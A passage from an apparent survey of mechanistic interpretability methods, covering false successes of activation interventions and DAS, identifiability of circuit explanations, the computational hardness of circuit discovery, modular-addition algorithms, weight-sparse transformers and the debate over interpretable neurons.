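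Liu and Chen compared several ways of recognising false successes across 1,405,500 interventions. One is to measure how far the altered state lies from the nearest natural state. Another, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is to rerun the intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If a neuron normally lies between 0 and 2 and the intervention drives it to 9, they set it to 2. If the answer's lead then disappears, the answer depended on unnatural activity. In a further version, they first move each later layer's activations to the nearest point on a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural states.

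The table gives the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The columns marked "in range" are for the hardest kind of pathway.

| Model and task | Distance from natural states, all pathways | Limiting ranges, other pathways | Limiting ranges, in range | Fitted surface, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
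| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
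| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance from natural states is mostly worse than guessing at telling false successes from genuine ones, because the false ones tend to lie closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

Limiting the ranges works well on the other three kinds of pathway, but it was designed to catch those kinds, and Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. The real test is the in-range pathways, where the fitted surface helps in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verbs but does no better than guessing on Qwen's pronouns. Individual results are also fragile. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, false successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

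DAS was good at finding planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with any of the three more visible kinds of pathway, the planted units supplied most of the answer's lead in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. They also tested a restricted version of DAS that could not use the genuine direction or the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. It still changed 8 to 26% of pronoun answers, mostly through the planted units. A high DAS score is therefore poor evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

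Liu and Chen then applied the range test to the original models, without planted units, and looked for successes in which unnatural activity contributed more than the whole lead of a typical answer. With patching, added averages and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, even when restricted DAS had to avoid only the genuine direction and the single direction of greatest variation, none of its 2,232 successes depended on unnatural activity to this extent.

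In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on pronouns depended on unnatural activity under the same restriction. The neurons involved are active on ordinary inputs, but the swap had pushed them outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the restriction itself, making the dependence look larger than it is. The affected method is also unusual in that it deliberately avoids the directions most likely to be genuine.

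To see what the test could miss, the researchers applied the same threshold to the planted pathways. The test detected 80 to 94% of false successes that used the three visible kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The results for GPT-2 and Pythia therefore suggest that the interventions don't rely on pushing neurons out of range, but they could still rely on unnatural combinations of individually normal values.

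### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping along a learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream removed 140.7% of the correct name's lead, while copying the whole residual stream removed 123.6%. Results like this are common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask in *Whose Effect Is It?* whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the search that found the direction. They compare every learned swap with copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning.

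Copying part of a network's state can change the output more than copying all of it, if the rest of the change has the opposite effect. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, and in Makelov and colleagues' network they do so exactly. Copying the whole state (5, 0, 5) over (1, 0, 1) raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Copying only the component along the direction with the largest effect, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises it by 8.3, to 9.3, and the rest of the change would lower it by 4.3. The network doesn't output 9.3 for either input, so the extra effect comes from choosing a direction for its large effect.

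The usual way of training DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect until the predicted answer is almost certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested what this does in fourteen models with up to 32 billion weights. They first intervened on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In 1,124 cases, they could show that some single direction had a larger effect than replacing the input, and DAS also exceeded that effect in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

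They also examined 18,221 places inside six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at a verb moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the input did, while the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the answer although copying the whole state did not detectably move it the same way, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median 4% as large as the effect of replacing the input.

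Much of the excess inside the models came from attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the later attention weights at their values from the base run, 58% of the excess disappeared, compared with only 10% of the effect of copying whole states. A learned direction can make later positions attend to a place they would otherwise mostly ignore.

Comparing a swap along one direction with copying the whole state takes little compute, and it shows that the size of a learned effect is a poor measure of what the network does. But it doesn't show whether a direction is genuine. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction passed their other checks even though it had a larger effect than copying the whole state. Their false direction in the small network gives 5, the same as copying the whole state, so the comparison doesn't reveal that it is false.

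### Remedies

One remedy is to penalise unnatural states while searching for a direction. Grant and colleagues average natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce, then penalise the swapped state for its distance from that average. In a DAS experiment on a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training with the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used in training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that closeness to natural states is the wrong target, because their false successes were often closer to those states.

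Liu and Chen penalize later layers instead, based on how far their activations are from natural ones. In GPT-2 on the pronoun task, with the three more visible kinds of pathway, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty therefore steered DAS back to the model's own mechanism. It didn't do so for restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted units. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on larger models.

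Another remedy is to move an altered state back to the nearest natural one after the intervention. Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on activations to do this. However, it is hard to decide which states count as natural. In the three-unit example, Grant and colleagues project the altered state onto the line between the two natural A states. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the false success through unit 3 disappears. But the other altered state projects to the same point, so the success through unit 1, which natural A inputs do use, disappears too. The midpoint between two natural states isn't necessarily natural, and mean ablation has the same problem.

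Li and Janson (2024) propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the constant that distorts the network's output least. This avoids some of the damage that zeros can cause, so it gives a fairer estimate of how much the network needs the component. But the best constant may still be a value the component never takes. For the neuron from the previous section that is always 11 or 9, a constant of 10 minimises the squared error. A constant also can't replace a swap, which is meant to insert different information.

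Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream rather than inside MLP layers, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. This prevents the failure they found, in which the normal signal bypasses the place being changed. It doesn't protect against hidden pathways in later layers, since Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream and DAS still found the planted pathways.

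## What complete access leaves undecided

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who can record all the activity in a brain and change any of it with unlimited precision. They ask how much more work those scientists would need to do to explain thought and behaviour. Researchers who study artificial networks already have this kind of access, limited mainly by computing time. But even if every intervention left the network in a natural state, several incompatible explanations could still fit the results, and there would be far too many possible experiments to run.

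### Explanations that pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Suppose y = abx, and we can measure x and y as often as we like. If y is always 6x, then ab is 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, so only the product is identifiable. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart with the available evidence, such as all pairs of numbers that multiply to 6.

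In a neural network, a researcher can look up a and b because they are weights. But a shorter account of what the weights do, such as the claim that the network follows a particular algorithm, may not be identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, A and B. XOR is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

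Méloux and colleagues compared two strategies. One is to look for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then interpret its neurons. The other is to choose an algorithm and then look for places where the network might carry it out.

The circuit-first strategy starts by running every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits got every answer right. The next step is to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. A set of labels passes if the labels in each layer always determine the labels in the next. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 passing sets each, or 45,543 in total.

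A smaller network shows how this can happen. Its first layer computes p = A + 2B and q = 2A + B. The later layers compute s = (p + q)/3 and output ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), which is correct for every input.

| Inputs (A, B) | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If both dividing lines are at 1.5, then p stands for B and q for A, so the first layer only copies the inputs. If the line for p is at 0.5 and the line for q is at 2.5, then p stands for "at least one input is 1" and q for "both inputs are 1", so the first layer has already done most of the computation. Both sets of labels give the right output in every row of the table.

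Copying activations between runs rules out both accounts. When p is copied from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 0), p and q are both 2 and the output is 2/3, which rounds to 1. If p stood for B and q for A, the output would be 0, because both inputs would count as 1. Copying p from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0) also gives 2/3, but the output should be 0 under the "at least one" account.

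The algorithm-first strategy uses swaps of this kind, so it is a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues tried it with two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and combines them. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A" and checks whether either is true. They searched for groups of neurons where every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicted, and found 159 perfect matches between the network and an algorithm, including some for each of the two.

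Some of the 159 may not actually conflict. If a value passes unchanged through two layers, for example, a researcher can locate it in either one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one mapping can connect the same network with the same algorithm. The two XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile because they involve different intermediate facts.

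Méloux and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the XOR experiment with other logic gates and with two to five neurons per hidden layer. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. These counts leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network.

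Less is known about large models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But when they trained a small network on up to four gates at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. A language model uses its neurons for a great many tasks, so it may allow fewer explanations of each behaviour than a small network with neurons to spare.

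Studies of language models have produced competing circuits. Researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the circuit they find can depend heavily on how they measure performance and how large an effect a connection must have to be kept.

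### Maps that can find any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms with groups of neurons. DAS allows a wider range of matches because it first maps the activations to new coordinates. In DAS this map is a rotation, but the general theory allows other kinds.

The choice of map matters because a map can turn one algorithm into another. Geiger and colleagues describe a system that receives two pairs of inputs and reports whether both pairs match or neither does. One model stores whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches. Another stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer. Anyone who knows one model's stored values can calculate the other's. If the researcher allows a map that does this calculation, swaps can't show which model is right.

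Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it.

In a made-up example, a network's activation equals its input, a whole number from 1 to 10, and the network answers "yes" if the activation is above 5. An algorithm proposed to explain the network stores whether the input is even or odd, then reports whether the input is above 5, but reverses its answer if the stored value is wrong. In ordinary runs the stored value is always right, so the algorithm and the network agree. If we swap "odd" into a run on 8, the algorithm predicts "no". An unrestricted map can translate the combination "8, odd" into an activation that no real input produces, such as 2.5, and the network then answers "no" as well. The map can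 also translate "3, even" into 7.5, and give each of the other eight mismatched combinations its own unused number. Every swap then has the predicted result, although the network never computes whether its input is even.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the map can always tell which input it is dealing with.
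- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that in practice language models can produce nearly any output.

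The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps to match the name-order algorithm for the Mary and John task to models with 31 to 410 million weights. The matching succeeded even for the two smallest models, which had failed to learn the task, and for models with random weights. In another experiment, rotations had suggested that a small network's third layer held the relevant variables in a less accessible form than earlier layers. With flexible maps, nearly every swap succeeded in every layer, so that difference disappeared.

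The obvious response is to restrict the maps, for example to rotations. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when a researcher has grounds to think the features are linear, meaning that they lie along directions in the activations. During training, the match found with rotations also tracked the largest model's progress on the task more closely than the match found with the most flexible map, which was almost perfect from the start. But growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, and rotations would miss it. Researchers faced the same problem with probes and never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

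Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the maps is also not enough. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and an existing direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The pair of values is then (−3, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (3, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". Swapping the component along the diagonal between the neuron and the verb direction, from the woman's sentence into the man's, adds (3, 3) and produces (0, 2). Because the second number is now positive, the model continues with "are" instead of "is", which makes it look as if the model chooses the verb according to the person's gender.

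This resembles the false direction in Makelov and colleagues' small network, except that the activation that changed the output there was zero on all real inputs, while the model here uses the verb direction all the time. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS, using a restricted class of linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found such false features in real models on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

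A more promising restriction is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps with one set of names and tested them with another, most of the maps' success disappeared. The same maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs. Geiger and colleagues also argue that which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

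### The number of experiments

A researcher who would accept any valid explanation still has to find one. Testing parts one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, such as backup heads. To be certain, the researcher would have to test all 2ⁿ subsets of the n parts.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2×10⁴³ subsets. Testing them all at a billion runs per second would take about 7×10²⁶ years. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs of heads and all 487,344 groups of three. But the circuit for Mary and John contains three name mover heads and eight backups, and there are about 9×10¹⁵ possible groups of eleven heads.

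A problem can be easy even when the number of subsets is large. If each head added a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which others were present, 145 runs would be enough to predict the result for every subset, with one run for the intact network and one for the removal of each of the 144 heads. The question is whether some shortcut works for every network, including those whose parts interact.

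In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) translated many of the questions that researchers ask about circuits into precise mathematical problems. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which also form part of every transformer layer. One problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most k neurons that by itself gives the right output for a certain input. Others are to decide whether ablating some small set of neurons, or patching in other values, would change the output.

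Many problems of finding circuits in a neural network have been proved intractable, even with complete access to the network. For those that concern a single input, no method can solve every case in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ for a network of size n, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Questions about all inputs are harder still, because even checking one proposed circuit may mean trying an enormous number of inputs. Many of the problems also stay hard when certain features of the network or the circuit, such as its depth, are small.

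Approximation doesn't help in general. For many of the problems, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out weaker guarantees, again under standard assumptions. These include always finding a circuit within ten neurons of the smallest, or within 10% of its size, and giving the right answer with high probability.

Some more modest questions are easy to answer. Researchers can quickly find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, because they only need to run the inputs and look at each neuron. They can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, but may contain many unnecessary ones.

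A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. A researcher can remove the neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right output, and we can assume that an empty one does not, so some removal must change the output from right to wrong. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. The researcher doesn't have to test every step. If the output is still right with half of the neurons gone, a change must come later, and otherwise one must have come earlier. Halving the range each time finds a change among 144 parts in about eight runs. The search is fast because a quasi-minimal circuit needs only one neuron whose removal makes the output wrong. A different order can lead to a different circuit.

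These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Finding the best delivery route is also intractable in general, yet companies plan good routes every day. Adolfi and colleagues show how to convert some of the hard circuit problems into problems that already have well-understood practical methods. In language models, the combined effect of several components is also usually roughly the sum of their separate effects. Once Gong and colleagues knew the name movers, they needed only two measurements per head to rank the likely backups and did not have to search through groups of eleven.

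Even with a good practical method, researchers can't be sure they missed nothing. This matters little for showing that a circuit contributes to a behaviour, but it matters more if a company wants to claim that no other part of a model can produce a dangerous behaviour, because that claim covers every combination of parts.

### Explanations that are useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having several valid explanations of a network is a problem. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two accounts of a network both predict its outputs and the effects of interventions, an engineer could likewise choose between them by convenience.

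The comparison works only if the accounts make identical predictions. The two formulations in physics are provably equivalent, but two circuits that agree on the test data may disagree on new inputs or after retraining. Simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between them, either. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that it could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

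How uniquely a researcher needs to identify a model's internal representations depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs only the activations up to a linear remixing, because its weights can adjust to the remixing. To steer a model towards politeness, a researcher may need to know which group of directions carries politeness, but not what each direction means. To edit one piece of knowledge without changing the rest, the researcher needs to know the individual elements.

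Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about pragmatic interpretability, the view of Nanda and colleagues (2025) that researchers should judge methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks rather than by whether they reveal the true mechanism. They argue that success on such a task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task and fail later. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which stopped working well when the data changed. A pragmatist could answer that testing on changed data would have revealed this without any theory of identifiability. Theory is more useful when researchers can't run the test in advance, such as when a situation will arise only after the model is released.

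### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask authors to state exactly what their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues want each paper to specify the quantity it measures, the kinds of intervention it considers and the set of explanations that would fit the same evidence. Researchers studying refusal might state that they measured the average change in the refusal rate on 500 prompts when they overwrote one layer's activations, and that overwriting other layers could have the same effect.

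In one study, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 papers to measure how far they went beyond the evidence. It compared the type of evidence (association, intervention or counterfactual) with the type of claim that the wording suggested. The wording was stronger than the evidence in 53.5% of the claims. In 12.4%, it was two levels stronger, for example when the only evidence for saying that a model "encodes" something was a trained probe. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstatement, 64%, and papers on practical applications the lowest, 35%.

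These figures depend on how one reads a few common words. The classification treats "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, but many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the information. The total falls to 47.0% if claims that rested only on such conventions are counted as acceptable. When seven language models repeated the classification, they agreed only moderately, and people checked only 12 of the 50 papers against the originals. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand the claims, not of how many are wrong.

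Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers they had selected for the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a test score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more did so in part.

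Lin and Liu then had two people classify 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section in any of them, but this adds little because both read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and such a section would normally be in the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a test score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two readers. The ten-paper audit examined the main texts, but only one person coded the papers and they weren't selected at random, so it can't show how common the problem is.

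The assumptions that Lin and Liu list are specific enough to test. One assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that the dictionary contains the network's own features rather than one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. An assumption behind DAS is that the search finds a real match rather than an accident of optimisation.

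Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what kind of argument supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the tests have substance.

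For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route by which the model picks the right name, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu want authors to test the first two. Nobody can test the first exhaustively, because there are 2×10⁴³ subsets of heads, so authors would also have to say which subsets they tried.

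## Reading structure from weights and neurons

A neural network's weights can be read without disturbing the network, as a programmer can read source code without breaking parts of it to see what they do. Researchers have worked out the whole algorithm of a few very small networks from their weights. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and researchers disagree about whether its neurons can be understood individually.

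### An algorithm found in the weights

In the best-known success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). In the version that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7.

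A clock does the same with 12. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. Adding the two angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network also adds numbers by turning them into angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, where ω = 2πk/113 for some frequency k:

1. The network converts the first number, a, into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for the second number, b.
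2. Its attention and MLP parts combine these into cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and use a similar formula for sin(ω(a + b)).
3. The output step gives every candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. If the network also uses k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.608 at that frequency, for a total of 0.39, compared with 2 for the right answer.

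Researchers can see these waves in the weights without running the network. The network stores one list of weights for each of the 113 numbers. The first entries of all the lists form a sequence of 113 values. A Fourier transform splits this sequence into waves of different frequencies, only a few of which stand out. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found three to eight such frequencies in the weights, activations and attention.

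Nanda and colleagues also used ablation to confirm the algorithm, removing chosen frequencies rather than whole neurons. If their account is right, removing the important frequencies should ruin the model's answers, while removing the others should do little harm. Much of the explanation came from analyzing the weights, but the full check included an intervention.

The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training called grokking. Networks like this one first memorise the sums they have seen, then, much later, quite suddenly start to get new sums right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm during training and found that it had grown gradually before the jump, though the test scores did not show this. The network then removed what it had memorised.

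Knowing the algorithm one network uses doesn't show how another network does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for modular addition. Simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover these variants.

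A researcher can also miss an algorithm by looking for it in the wrong coordinates. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of Fourier transform, which suited addition but not multiplication. Numbers can be multiplied by writing them as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. With a transform that follows the exponents, only a few frequencies stand out again, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

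In both cases, mathematicians already knew a rule that the researchers could recognise in the weights, but there is no such rule for continuing an English sentence.

### Networks trained to be readable

In an ordinary (dense) language model, nearly every weight is non-zero, and one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid this by forcing most of the weights to zero during training, which left few connections that could contribute to a behaviour.

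For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by adding connections.

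In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on the project, compares these circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The older circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and Wang and colleagues didn't try to explain the MLPs. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the older circuit comes from an existing model and the others come from models built to be readable.

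The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need. The 16-fold figure compares models with similar loss, so it doesn't measure how much computing the sparse model needed to reach that loss. Suppose a dense layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights. If only one weight in a thousand may be non-zero, a sparse layer needs about 32,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs to have a million non-zero weights. Its full table then has about a billion entries, and ordinary chips spend time multiplying by the zeros. Gao accepts that circuit sparsity can't scale to the most capable models. The more realistic goal is a readable model about as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build a readable GPT-2.

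Even the sparse models are only partly understood. Gao writes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. The test those circuits passed was also weaker than causal scrubbing. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging about the sparse models themselves. It tested single weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, in a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and in the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. This also means that the same weight-by-weight reading doesn't work on the dense models people use.

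OpenAI's researchers tried to connect sparse and dense models with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. They train the bridges and a sparse model alongside an existing dense model. A run can then pass through some layers of each model and still predict text well. This might let researchers study a dense model through the readable sparse one. But as with the replacement models that Ameisen and colleagues built, good predictions don't guarantee that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

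Training for readability can also make some features harder to read. Anthropic had earlier tried an activation function called SoLU, which made more neurons interpretable. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, this may have further obscured other features that were already hard to read.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The simplest way to read an existing network is to look at what makes each neuron active. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers found a polysemantic neuron, one that responded to unrelated things, in this case cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network's features overlap across the same neurons. Small networks trained on artificial data did this when few features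 were active at once.

Neurons also scored poorly on measures of interpretability at the time. The median neuron in a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's interpretability scale. An OpenAI project in the same year rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient criterion. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations using a larger dictionary of features, seemed to recover features that were mixed together in the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that even in InceptionV1, SAEs found curve detectors that had been missing from the neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

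A neuron can respond to two unrelated things without any superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron is active for both features, but there is no superposition because the features are at right angles and there are as many neurons as features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only indirect evidence of superposition.

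### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata re-examines the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the required shape.

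InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to its architecture and to weak tools. In a retrained version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of space caused unrelated features to share neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most sharing of that kind.

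Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An offshoot can look unrelated to someone who sees only the final result. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together.

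These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool assigned this neuron unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Closer examinations of small samples found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered. Cammarata included the 90% figure because early readers wanted a rough number, and advises against treating it as precise.

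The history of that neuron supports calling "iy" and "do it yourself" related, but a judge who allows enough kinds of connection could relate almost any two things. The estimate would be more convincing if people who didn't know the theory reached similar numbers, and if neurons did much better than random mixtures of neurons judged by the same rules.

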